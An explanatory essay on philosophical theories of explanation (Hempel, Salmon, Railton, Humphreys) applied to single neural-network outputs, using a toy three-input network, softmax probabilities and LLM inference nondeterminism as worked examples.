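# How to explain a single neural network output: probabilities, causes and attributions

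## What there is to explain in a single network output

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying simple non-linear functions. Neural networks classify medical images, sort applications and write text. People often want to know why a network gave a particular output. A radiologist might ask why it labelled a mammogram "dense", or an applicant why a bank's software turned them down. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes something an explanation of an event, mostly using diseases, shadows and decaying atoms as examples. More recently, machine-learning researchers have written procedures that produce an explanation alongside an output. Neither field has settled on one account, and some of the disagreement arises because "the output" can refer to several things.

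### From input to score to output

The running example in *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) is a network that classifies mammograms by breast tissue density as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. The network receives the image as a set of numbers and has 18 layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs agree well enough with examples that people have labelled. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The last layer produces one number for each category, called the category's score, or logit.

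Scores can take any value, so most systems convert them into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The mammogram software then assigns the image to the most probable category, which is always the one with the highest score.

A language model does the same with a far longer list of categories. Each category is a token, a word or piece of a word that could come next in the text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual rules for choosing a token from the scores. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability, while random sampling draws a token at random according to the softmax probabilities. At one step in an answer recorded in the paper, a model gave 49.75% to "know", 43.91% to "have" and 3.18% to "need". A system that samples from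 these probabilities will write "have" about 44% of the time. A system that uses greedy decoding will write "know" every time it gets these scores, so the 49.75% is not the chance of any outcome.

### The example network

A very small network makes it easier to keep these things apart. It has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each of which is 0 or 1, and a single score:

score = 2*a* + *b* − 2*c* − 0.5

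The output is 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1,1,1), where the score is 2 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is 1. If the system sampled its output instead, the chance of a 1 would be given by the sigmoid function 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)), the two-category version of softmax, and would be about 0.62. A table of eight rows, one for each possible input, describes the network's whole behaviour.

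| *a*, *b*, *c* | Score | Output | Chance of a 1 if sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 1, 0, 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |

Networks in use can have billions of weights, and much of the practical difficulty of explaining them comes from their size. The example is too small to have that difficulty, so if two people can both see the table and still disagree about why the output on (1,1,1) was 1, they disagree about what an explanation is.

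### The fact to be explained

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes how the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim split an explanation into two parts in 1948. The explanandum is the sentence "describing the phenomenon to be explained", and the explanans is the set of sentences offered to account for it. For the example network, the explanandum could be "the output on (1,1,1) was 1", and the explanans could be the formula, the three input values and the rule about positive scores.

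Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanans of this sort is available for any network, because the classification can be deduced from a list of every weight, the input values and the rule that the most probable category is chosen. On their account, the length of the list greatly affects whether anyone can understand it, but not whether it is an explanation. They accept that people will find many such explanations bad or unsatisfying. The example shows that even a short explanation can be unsatisfying, because the deduction uses *c* = 1 in the same way as *a* = 1, although *c* lowered the score and *a* raised it.

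It also matters whether the deduction is meant to explain the score or the output. If the question is why the score was 0.5, every input counts by a definite amount. Switching *a* to 0 would have lowered the score by 2, switching *b* to 0 would have lowered it by 1, and switching *c* to 0 would have raised it by 2. If the question is why the output was 1, only the inputs whose removal would have changed the output to 0 count, and these are *a* and *b*. Although *a* mattered twice as much as *b* to the score, it didn't matter twice as much to the decision, because switching either one to 0 on its own would have taken the score below zero.

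Sampling adds two more things to explain, the probability of an output and the result of the draw. The formula fully explains why the chance of a 1 was 0.62. Beyond that probability, nothing in the network explains why the draw came out as 1 instead of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position on radioactive decay, that quantum mechanics explains the probability that an atom decays but not the individual decay.

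Asking why one thing happened rather than another is a separate question. Bas van Fraassen held in a 1980 book that every why-question has a contrast class, a set of alternatives that the context supplies, and asks why one thing is the case rather than the others. Someone who asks why a conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped and its neighbour is straight, or why it is warped today when it was straight yesterday, and these questions need different answers. The same is true of questions about the recorded step from the language model. By the softmax formula, "know" scored about 0.12 higher than "have" and about 2.75 higher than "need". A feature of the prompt that added 2 points to both "know" and "have" would explain much of why the model wrote "know" rather than "need", but not why it wrote "know" rather than "have".

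The example has only two outputs, so the alternative to 1 is 0, but the contrast still narrows the question. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, starts with the open question of why a person received a certain prediction, narrows it to why the prediction was 0 rather than 1, and narrows it again to which similar inputs would have received the other prediction. For (1,1,1), the nearest such inputs are (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). Räz does not accept that every explanation needs a contrast. When the model is simple enough, such as a linear model with few variables, he thinks a description of the model fully answers the open question. He also warns that a contrast can leave out what most needs explaining. For example, an applicant who learns which change to her input would have reversed the decision has not learned why the bank uses this model rather than another.

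By that standard, the formula for the example network is already a full answer, and that may well be right. But the formula is the same for all eight inputs, and someone who asks about (1,1,1) usually wants to know which parts of the formula to look at for that input.

### Where a probability can come from

If the weights and input are fixed, the same arithmetic in the same order gives the same score, so under the positive-score rule the probability of output 1 on the input (1,1,1) is 1. A probability between 0 and 1 must come from something other than this arithmetic, and there are three possible sources.

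One is sampling, the source of the 0.62. Even sampling is usually not truly random, because the software draws from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who had the seed and knew how the program used it could work out the draw in advance.

A probability can also come from a factor that the description leaves unspecified. The description "*a* is 1" fits four of the eight inputs, and three of those four produce a 1, so the probability of output 1 given *a* = 1 is 3/4 if the four are equally likely. Nothing is drawn at random, and the person who states the 3/4 may know what *b* and *c* were. Social scientists routinely work with probabilities of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the equations in their standard causal models are deterministic and an "error term" supplies the chance.

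A commercial language model's output can depend on a factor that users don't specify and few would think of. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He reports giving one large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding, which should produce the same text every time. He got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

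The texts differed because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The server's software chooses the order partly by how many requests it is handling at once. With software that keeps the order the same regardless of load, all 1,000 texts were identical. The figure of 992 in 1,000 therefore depends on other people's traffic as much as on the model. A user cannot see that traffic, but an operator who had logged it could have predicted each of the 1,000 texts with certainty.

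Rounding of this kind can change the output only when the two leading scores are very close, as they were in Yuan and colleagues' example. On a second run, with the system configured differently, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the answer changed. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the way the processor schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputes this, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gave results identical to the last bit.

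A newer experiment supports the second account. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model twice on the same sequences, one at a time, and found no differences. When they ran the sequences in batches of 32, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at each of those steps the leading score had been ahead by less than 0.05. They tested only one model at one numerical precision, and coarser number formats produce larger errors. The example network is not affected, because its score of 0.5 is far from a tie and computers store all the numbers in its formula exactly.

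Even the weights can be unspecified. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions that providers may replace the model behind a product name without notice. A user who asks the same question twice, a month apart, may therefore get answers from two different networks.

The remaining source is the explainer's own ignorance. Suppose an auditor knows the input (1,1,1) and most of the formula, but thinks the weight on *c* is equally likely to be −2 or −4. With −4 the score would be −1.5 and the output 0. Before she sees the output, her probability for a 1 is 1/2, and it moves to 1 or 0 once she learns the weight. Her 1/2 describes what she knows, whereas the 3/4 for *a* = 1 describes the network together with a distribution over its inputs and stays the same however much she learns. In practice the two kinds of probability can be hard to separate. For example, a user who sends a question to a busy server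 leaves the server's load out of the description and also has no way to find it out.

None of these figures is the probability that the output is correct. The mammogram network agreed with expert readers on 77% of its test images across the four categories, and Erasmus and colleagues explain that kind of figure by the training procedure and the training data. The network's accuracy over many images is a separate thing to explain, and it can be high or low whatever the reason for the label on any one image.

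### The example network's probabilities

Suppose each of the three inputs is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. We can then count rows in the first table to find the probability of output 1 given whichever inputs a description fixes. A different input distribution would give different probabilities.

| Fixed at 1 | Inputs that fit | Of these, output 1 | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
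| nothing | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| *a* | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| *b* | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| *c* | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| *a* and *b* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *a* and *c* | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *b* and *c* | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for *a* and *b* match throughout, although *a* has twice the weight, because the output is 1 exactly when at least two of the conditions *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 hold. If the system sampled its output, the difference in weight would affect the result. Fixing *a* at 1 would give an average chance of about 0.69 of outputting 1, compared with 0.59 for *b*.

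The effect of *c* is less consistent. Fixing *c* at 1 lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/4 when nothing else is fixed, and from 3/4 to 1/2 when *a* is already fixed. It has no effect when *a* and *b* are both already fixed.

Four views of explanation use these facts differently. On the view that goes back to Hempel and Wesley Salmon, an explanation of an uncertain outcome states how probable it was, given certain factors. A causal explanation lists the causes on each side, here *a* and *b* for the output and *c* against it, and does not require a probability. Attribution methods from machine learning give each input a share of the result, for instance 2 for *a*, 1 for *b* and −2 for *c*. These shares add up to 1, which is how much higher the score is on (1,1,1) than on (0,0,0). A probability-bounded explanation names a few factors and gives a minimum probability that the output stays the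 same while they are held fixed. Here the probability is at least 3/4 if only *a* is held fixed, and the output is certain to stay the same if both *a* and *b* are.

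## The view that an explanation states how probable the output was

Suppose the example network samples its output and draws a 1 on the input (1,1,1). An explanation can list the weights, the inputs and the score, and also state that the probability of drawing a 1 was 0.62. An explanation that named the inputs but left out the probability would read the same whether the network draws a 1 in 99% of such cases or in 1%. The person asking would usually want to know which kind of network it was.

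Wesley Salmon, in *Statistical Explanation* (1971), made the general case for citing probabilities. Someone who knows every relevant factor, and the probability of the outcome for each combination of factors, can tell what to bet on, at what odds, and how strongly to have expected the outcome that occurred. "What more could one ask of an explanation?" he wrote. His best cases come from physics. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, and on the best theory he knew, no fact about an atom shows that it will decay in the next minute, so if its small probability of decaying doesn't explain the decay, nothing does.

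Probabilities also provide a test of whether a fact belongs in an explanation. If the outcome is equally probable with and without the fact, the fact does not help explain it. Carl Hempel's earlier model used probabilities but did not apply this test.

### Hempel's inductive-statistical model

For Hempel, an explanation is an argument that gives good reason to expect the event. Its premises entail that the event occurs if they include a law without exceptions, but can only strongly support that conclusion if the law is statistical. Hempel called the statistical kind of explanation inductive-statistical. In one of his examples, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he was given penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. The general form is that almost all F are G, this thing is F, and so, with high probability, it is G. The premises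 must be true, the argument must depend on the statistical law, and the probability must be high.

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon discusses the philosopher D. H. Mellor's defence of the last condition. Mellor holds that explaining an event means showing why it had to happen, and that a high probability partly shows this. Salmon objects that measuring how nearly some facts entail an event requires a starting probability for every statement in the language. There are infinitely many ways to assign these probabilities and no good reason to prefer one.

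Hempel himself had a different worry, that true statistical laws can support opposite conclusions about the same event. Three of the four inputs with *a* = 1 give output 1, so if 3/4 counts as high, the fact that *a* was 1 explains an output of 1. But the input (1,1,1) also has *c* = 1, and three of the four inputs with *c* = 1 give output 0. An argument of the same form and strength would therefore have explained an output of 0.

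In 1965 Hempel answered with a rule he called the requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose an explanation places an event in class F, where outcome G has probability *r*. If accepted knowledge also places the event in a narrower class within F, that knowledge must include the fact that G has probability *r* there too. Hempel made an exception for probabilities that follow from mathematics alone, because every event in F with outcome G is certain to have outcome G. He had compared an earlier version of the rule to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

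Under this rule, someone who knows that *a* and *c* are both 1 can't use either of the two arguments. When both are 1, the probability of output 1 is 1/2, which isn't high, so she has no explanation of either output. Once she learns that *b* is also 1, that probability becomes 1 and she can deduce the output.

### Facts that make no difference

Salmon's counterexamples meet all of Hempel's requirements. One explains John Jones's recovery from a cold within a week by saying that he took vitamin C and that nearly all colds treated with vitamin C clear up within a week. The premises are true and the probability is high, but colds clear up within a week anyway. The philosopher Henry Kyburg found that deductive explanations have the same weakness. His example explains why a sample of table salt dissolved in water by saying that someone had cast a dissolving spell on it and that all salt under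 a dissolving spell dissolves in water.

Maximal specificity doesn't exclude these cases, because it only excludes classes that are too wide, and "people with colds who took vitamin C" is too narrow. Any still narrower class has the same recovery rate, so the class satisfies the rule. The same problem would arise if the example network had a fourth input *d* with a weight of 0. The output is 1 whenever *a*, *b* and *d* are all 1, so an explanation could cite *d* = 1 and still be a valid deduction from true premises.

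Salmon granted that Hempel could deal with the examples through a small amendment, requiring the largest class that satisfies his rule, which would be everyone with a cold. But Salmon thought this left the real mistake in place, because Hempel would still be asking whether the probability was high when he should have asked whether the cited facts changed it.

### Salmon's statistical-relevance model

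Salmon starts with a question of the form "Why does this member of class A have property B?" The prior probability is the probability of B within A, the class named in the question. For the example network, A could be all eight inputs and B could be producing output 1, which gives a prior of 1/2 if the inputs are equally likely.

The next step is to divide A by factors that are statistically relevant to B. A factor C is relevant within A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). The division continues until every cell is homogeneous, meaning that no further factor would split it into parts with different probabilities of B.

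Only factors that someone could check without knowing the outcome may divide a cell. Otherwise "draws that produced a red ball" would split any set of draws from an urn into one group where the probability of red is one and another where it is zero. Hempel's exception for mathematical truths was meant to prevent this, but Salmon shows that it is too weak. Draws whose colour lies at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet are all red, but the exception doesn't cover them because this is a fact about colour rather than a mathematical truth.

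Cells with the same probability then merge. Hexed salt and unhexed salt both dissolve with probability 1, so they go into one cell and the hexing disappears from the explanation. Salmon gives two other reasons against irrelevant divisions. They leave fewer cases in each cell from which to estimate a probability, and they can make other cells less homogeneous. If hexed salt has its own cell, for example, unhexed salt has to go in with sand, wood and gold. Salmon requires every cell to be homogeneous, whereas Hempel cared only about the class that contains the event.

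A factor can also be relevant and still not explain anything. A sudden drop in a barometer reading makes a storm much more probable, but nobody thinks that the barometer explains the storm. Salmon borrows Reichenbach's notion of screening off to deal with this. Factor D screens off factor C from B when

P(B | A, C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C).

Once the description includes a widespread drop in air pressure, adding the barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm. But if the description includes only the reading, adding the drop in pressure does change the probability, because barometers can malfunction. The explanation therefore includes the air pressure and leaves out the reading.

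The finished explanation is a list, followed by a statement of where the event falls:

- P(B | A and C₁) = p₁, P(B | A and C₂) = p₂, and so on to Cₙ, with every cell homogeneous and no two probabilities equal
- the event belongs to cell Cₖ

The list isn't an argument, and none of its probabilities has to be high. Salmon accepted that the list could explain an improbable outcome, so the same list can explain whichever outcome occurs. He was less sure that statistics were enough, and wrote that he would have serious misgivings about the model if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms.

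### The procedure on the example network

Suppose an observer of the example network can see *a* and *c* but not *b*. The output was 1, and she wants to know why. The values of *a* and *c* divide the eight possible input combinations into four cells.

| *a* | *c* | Inputs in the cell | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) | 1/2 |
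| 0 | 0 | (0,0,0) and (0,1,0) | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | (0,0,1) and (0,1,1) | 0 |

The two middle cells have the same probability, so they merge. Her explanation is that output 1 has probability 1 when *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, 1/2 when *a* and *c* are equal, and 0 when *a* is 0 and *c* is 1, and that *a* and *c* were equal this time.

The probability for her input is 1/2, the same as before she looked at anything. Hempel would say she has explained nothing. Salmon discusses a game with the same structure, in which a player picks one of three pennies at random and tosses it. The pennies' chances of heads are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The penny lands heads and turns out to be the fair one. Salmon counts this as an explanation, although the probability of heads is still 1/2, because the player now knows how the chance of heads differs between the pennies and which penny was tossed.

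That seems right, but merging puts an input where *a* raised the score and *c* lowered it in the same cell as an input where both were absent. The observer can no longer tell from the list that *a* = 1 made the output more likely and *c* = 1 made it less likely.

Her middle cell is also homogeneous only as far as she knows, because *b* would split it into ones and zeros. Salmon calls such a class epistemically homogeneous. His definition requires cells that really are homogeneous, but he allows a weaker version for anyone who finds that too strict.

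He also measures how much dividing there is to do by taking the difference between the prior and the final probability for each member of the class, squaring it, averaging the squares and multiplying by 4, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If all three inputs are visible, every final probability is 0 or 1, every difference is 1/2, and the result is 1. If only *a* and *c* are visible, the probability changes by 1/2 for half of the members and doesn't change for the other half, so the result is 1/2. By this measure, *a* and *c* account for half of the variation in the output and *b* accounts for the rest.

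### Railton's exact chances

Peter Railton kept Hempel's emphasis on laws but dropped the requirement that the explained event be highly probable. In his dissertation, Railton (1980) distinguished whether a law covers an event from whether the event was to be expected, which Hempel had not distinguished. A law covers a radioactive decay even though the decay was not to be expected, and Railton thought the law was what mattered.

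In his own model, a theory first yields a law that gives the exact chance of an outcome in given circumstances. From this law and the fact that the circumstances held, we deduce the chance of the outcome on this occasion. A note in brackets then adds that the outcome occurred, which is not itself deduced. For a sampled output from the example network, the law is the sigmoid formula, the circumstances are the input (1,1,1), the chance is about 0.62, and the note is that a 1 was drawn.

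Railton did not think that people usually give explanations in this form. He described an ideal text, which would contain everything relevant to why the event occurred, including the derivations of the laws and the history that led up to it. An actual explanation supplies part of this text. For a language model the ideal text would be enormous, and "the model wrote 'Queens' because the prompt named Feynman" would be a fragment of it. A short statement can therefore be explanatory even though it is incomplete.

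This model of explanation requires the probability to be a real chance. Software usually draws from a pseudorandom generator, so an ideal text for a sampled output would include the seed and the generator's procedure. The draw can then be deduced, and the explanation no longer needs the probability of 0.62. That probability still describes how the network behaves across many seeds.

### Sufficient statistics and the information bottleneck

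Räz connected Salmon's model to neural networks more directly. He proved that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, a concept from statistics. A statistic is any quantity calculated from data. It is sufficient for an outcome if knowing it gives the same probabilities for the outcome as knowing all the data. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic, which makes it the coarsest one.

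In the example with *b* hidden, the data are the values of *a* and *c*, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the difference *a* − *c*. Output 1 has probability 1 when the difference is 1, 1/2 when it is 0, and 0 when it is −1. These three values correspond to the three merged cells. In general, if data values are grouped together whenever they give the outcome the same probability, then knowing the group predicts the outcome as well as knowing the data. Any other sufficient statistic must also separate data values that give the outcome different probabilities, so it determines the group.

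Räz's link to deep learning goes through the information bottleneck, a method for compressing an input X into a summary T that keeps information about a target Y. It looks for the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets how much information about the target is worth. If T has to keep all the information about Y, the most compressed choice is a minimal sufficient statistic. With a lower β, T can lose some relevant information in return for being smaller. On one theory of deep learning, training leads a network towards solving a problem of this kind. If so, its layers would be approximating one of Salmon's partitions without anyone having asked them to.

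Researchers dispute whether ordinary training does this. Even if it does, Y is normally the label the network was trained to predict. For the mammogram software, the partition would group images by how probable each of the expert's density ratings was, which could explain much about why the network is accurate. But someone who asks why the software called one image "dense" is asking about the software's output, which may differ from the expert's rating. If Y is instead the output of a network with no sampling, the minimal sufficient statistic is the output itself.

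### Whether the classical models apply unchanged

Erasmus and colleagues think that explaining neural networks requires no new theory, because four established models of explanation apply to networks as they do to anything else in science. Two are Hempel's deductive and inductive-statistical models, and the other two are about causes and mechanisms. They also think complexity is no obstacle, because a conclusion that follows from one law still follows if we replace that law with a hundred laws that entail it. Additional statistical facts may raise or lower the probability of the conclusion, but the inference is still of the same kind.

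They accept that adding a fact about hexing makes an explanation worse, but say it is still an explanation. They add that the complexity of an accurate network isn't irrelevant in the way the spell is. That is partly wrong for a single output. On the input (1,1,0), the weight of −2 on *c* gets multiplied by 0, so any other weight would have given the same score. A full list of a large network's weights will contain many that made no difference to the output, and Salmon's relevance test would remove them.

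In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the claim is either trivial, if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, or false, if the claim is that someone can always give a true account of what produced it. He points out that Erasmus and colleagues use the inductive-statistical model only to explain how accurate a network is, whereas Hempel designed it to explain individual events. He also finds it unclear how details of training could serve as statistical laws.

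Páez also does not think that the model would work for a single output. He argues that a trained network "does not behave stochastically", so its weights supply no probabilities. That leaves only a correlation between kinds of input and kinds of output, for instance that a good cat detector nearly always answers "cat" when given a picture of a cat. Páez says that this only repeats that the detector is reliable. The objection is a good one against Hempel's model. Salmon would say that the presence of a cat is relevant, because it changes the probability of the answer "cat", but that the exact pixels screen it off. Neither side tries out Salmon's model. Páez's remark about stochastic behaviour also needs a qualification, since a language model that samples its tokens does get its probabilities from its weights.

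Páez makes two main arguments against the deductive model, and they aren't equally strong. The first is that Hempel's laws must be general, while a list of weights is only a set of particular facts about one artefact. Erasmus and colleagues can answer that the formula given by the weights covers every possible input, but it still describes only one network, and Hempel did not allow laws to refer to particular things.

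The second is that nobody can check whether the list is true, because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour and no amount of training data could determine which of them a network has. That is a problem for anyone trying to infer the weights from data, including a user who can only send inputs to a company's model. The company, however, can read the weights from a file. Páez is right that reading them does not make the network understandable, but Erasmus and colleagues say so too.

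He rejects the two causal models because a network's operations are mathematical, so talk of signals passing between its units is only an analogy. The electronics are physical, but he sees no way to match the events in them to the steps of the calculation.

### The exact input

Hempel's and Salmon's models run into trouble with networks because they require an explainer to use what is known about the case, which for a network usually includes the exact input. The narrowest reference class is then the set of runs on that input. If there is no sampling and the weights and arithmetic are fixed, the output that occurred has probability 1 in that class and any other output has probability 0, whatever the input or network.

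Salmon considered whether all homogeneous classes are like this. He described determinists as people who believe that a class is homogeneous only when all of its members have the property or none do, and he regarded this belief as a declaration of faith. For a network of this kind, the belief follows from the arithmetic.

His procedure does not have to separate every input, because cells with equal probabilities merge. For the example network two cells remain, the four inputs that give a 1 and the four that give a 0. The probabilities are 1 and 0, as they would be for any other two-output network that does not sample and gives each output for some inputs. Only the description of the cell is informative. "At least two of *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0" is a good description and explains a lot. Nobody has a comparable description for the mammogram network, and "the images that the software labels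 dense" describes the cell correctly without explaining anything.

Screening off doesn't help either. Salmon observed that later events in a causal chain tend to screen off earlier ones, and in a network the score screens off the individual inputs. The probability of output 1 is 3/4 given only that *a* was 1, but it is 1 given that the score was positive, whatever *a* was. The rule therefore removes *a* and leaves the explanation that the output was 1 because the score was positive, which is true but hardly ever what the person wanted to know.

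An explainer can get back to a probability like 3/4 by leaving a factor out of the description. Salmon allowed this when the missing factors were unknown or too much trouble to find out, as with the exact motion of a tossed coin. Otherwise, he called it a serious methodological error. Neither exception applies to someone who has the recorded input and can rerun the network in a fraction of a second. She may still have a good reason to say that *a* = 1 gives a probability of 3/4, such as wanting to know how far *a* alone determines the output. But this probability differs from how probable the actual output was, and it depends on which inputs she leaves open and how likely she takes their values to be. The philosopher Paul Humphreys wanted explanations to keep the factors and drop the probability.

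## The view that an explanation names causes for and against, without a probability

In 1981, doctors in Los Angeles and New York noticed that unusual numbers of young men had previously rare illnesses, including a cancer called Kaposi's sarcoma and a form of pneumonia. Researchers eventually found an explanation, a group of retroviruses. Humphreys opens the 1989 essay *Scientific Explanation* with this case because the doctors were looking for a cause, not an argument or a set of sentences. Once they knew the cause, they could truthfully say why a man was ill without knowing everything that had raised or lowered his risk.

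### Because of some causes, despite others

Most events outside a laboratory have several causes, and Humphreys wants explanations to distinguish them. For example, adding enzyme speeds up an enzyme reaction and high-energy radiation slows it down, and experimenters can isolate each effect. He also wants an explanation to show which causes favoured the event and which worked against it. Because people rarely know all the causes, an explanation should be able to leave some out and still be true. He calls these three constraints multiplicity, diversity and incompleteness.

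Bubonic plague kills between 50 and 90 percent of untreated patients. Antibiotics such as tetracycline reduce this to between 5 and 10 percent. Suppose that Albert catches the plague, takes tetracycline and dies anyway. In Humphreys's form, the explanation is that Albert died because of the plague, despite the tetracycline. It would be absurd to say that he died because of the plague and the tetracycline.

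The general form is "Y occurred in system S at time t because of Φ, despite Ψ". Φ is a list of contributing causes, which raise the chance of Y, and Ψ is a list of counteracting causes, which lower it. Ψ can be empty, but if Φ is empty there is no explanation. Strictly, only the causes in Φ explain Y. Ψ shows whether any causes worked against those in Φ, and Humphreys thinks we need to know this to fully understand how Y came about.

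The plague percentages help decide which list each cause belongs in, but they don't appear in the explanation of Albert's death. Humphreys had already held in *Aleatory Explanations Expanded* (1983) that explanations of chancy events need not give probability values.

### Which factors count as causes

John Stuart Mill held that a real cause of an event produces it whatever the other circumstances are. If X produces Y only when Z is also present, the cause is X together with Z. Humphreys adapts this idea to chances with a requirement he calls invariance. In all circumstances, a contributing cause must raise the chance of the outcome and a counteracting cause must lower it, though the size of the change can vary.

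Invariance is a weaker requirement than Hempel's maximal specificity. If researchers discover another factor that affects the chance of dying from plague, they have to revise every probability they calculated without it. But they can still say that plague contributed to Albert's death, unless the new factor makes plague harmless or protective.

The condition also covers deterministic events, provided that the factors change some quantity. Raising the voltage across a wire raises the current, just as a contributing cause raises a chance. Suppose that a heater alone would warm a room by 10°C, an air conditioner alone would cool it by 5°C, and the room warms by 5°C when both are running. The room got warmer because of the heater, despite the air conditioner. But if the question is why it warmed by exactly 5°C, Humphreys prefers the answer "because of the heater and the air conditioner", since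 the exact figure depends on both. A deterministic explanation of a quantity's exact value therefore puts every relevant factor after "because".

Whether a factor raises or lowers something depends on what we compare it with. *ポール・ハンフリーズの確率因果の理論*, 網谷's study of the theory in Humphreys's 1989 book, says the comparison is with a "neutral state". For the plague, the neutral state is presumably not having the bacillus. For a network input, the neutral state can be much less clear. If *c* in the example network could be 0, 1 or 2, then *c* = 1 would lower the score compared with 0 and raise it compared with 2, and nothing in the formula makes 0 or 2 the neutral state.

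### The example network in this form

With 0 as the neutral state, the explanation of the example network's output on (1,1,1) is that it was 1 because *a* was 1 and *b* was 1, despite *c* being 1. We can check invariance by switching each input from 0 to 1 under all four settings of the other two inputs.

| Input switched from 0 to 1 | Change in score | Change in the chance of a 1, if sampled | Change in the output, without sampling |
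|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | +2 | +0.30 to +0.44 | 0 to 1 in two settings, none in the other two |
| *b* | +1 | +0.11 to +0.24 | 0 to 1 in two settings, none in the other two |
| *c* | −2 | −0.30 to −0.44 | 1 to 0 in two settings, none in the other two |

All three inputs pass the test for the score. They also pass for the chance of a 1 when the system samples, because each effect varies in size but not in direction. Humphreys assumes that chances are physical features of an indeterministic system, and a pseudorandom generator doesn't provide chances of that kind. But the program also calculates the 0.62 as a quantity, so his extension to quantities covers it.

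Without sampling, no single input passes. For example, when *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, the output is 1 whatever *a* is, so *a* has no effect in those settings. Mill would advise naming a combination instead. Switching *a* and *b* together from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1 whether *c* is 0 or 1, so the pair is an invariant cause. On this strict reading, the explanation drops the "despite" clause, because *c* makes no difference to the output once *a* and *b* are both 1. The clause still belongs in an explanation of a fact that *c* did affect, such as the score being higher on (1,1,1) than on (0,0,0).

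A looser condition, that no circumstance may reverse the factor's effect, would allow the original sentence. It seems to fit networks that choose the highest score better, because one category often scores so far above the others that changing a single factor doesn't change the choice. It would be odd if such cases prevented the factor from ever being a cause.

Many networks will fail the looser condition too. A network that rates film reviews may raise its rating when "not" comes before "bad" and lower it when "not" comes before "good". The word "not" then has no invariant effect, so the explanation has to name the phrase "not bad". Naming a two-word phrase keeps the explanation short. But if the effect of one pixel depends on thousands of others, the smallest combination with an invariant effect might be most of the image, and a list of causes would be almost as long as the input.

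### Two arguments against giving the probability

Humphreys objects to probabilities mainly because they make partial explanations false. Hempel, Salmon and Railton all required a statistical explanation to give the true probability of the event. Papineau (1985), in *Probabilities and Causes*, notes that this standard view requires an explanation to include every relevant factor.

Suppose a heavy smoker dies of lung cancer. His chance of dying from it also depended very slightly on cosmic radiation from Alpha Centauri, on a trait inherited from a great-great-grandfather and on particles from a smokestack in Salem, Oregon. A probability calculated without any one of these factors is wrong, so an explanation that includes that probability is false. Nobody ever knows all such factors, so if an explanation had to include a probability, hardly anyone could give a true explanation of the death.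 "He died because he smoked heavily" avoids the problem, because it stays true whatever the smokestack contributed. Humphreys compares this to English law's distinction between the truth and the whole truth.

Partial lists are also easy to combine. If one person finds that *a* contributed to the output and another finds that *b* did, together they know that both did. Suppose instead that they report probabilities, with all inputs equally likely. One reports that output 1 has probability 3/4 when *a* is 1, and the other reports the same probability when *b* is 1. These figures don't determine the probability when *a* and *b* are both 1, which is 1 in the example network but 1/2 in some other networks with the same figures.

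Humphreys counts one list of causes as a better explanation than another if it includes everything on the other list and more. That leaves many pairs unranked, such as "because of *a*" and "because of *b*". In his master's thesis, *Models of Scientific Explanation*, Sutton (2005) prefers Humphreys's model to its rivals but argues that its way of telling good explanations from bad ones has counterexamples and needs changing.

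The other argument is that a complete list of causes already fixes the probability, even if nobody can calculate it. For a sampled output, the inputs and the formula fix the probability of 0.62. Stating the probability after citing all the causes would add only a chance, and "chance alone explains nothing".

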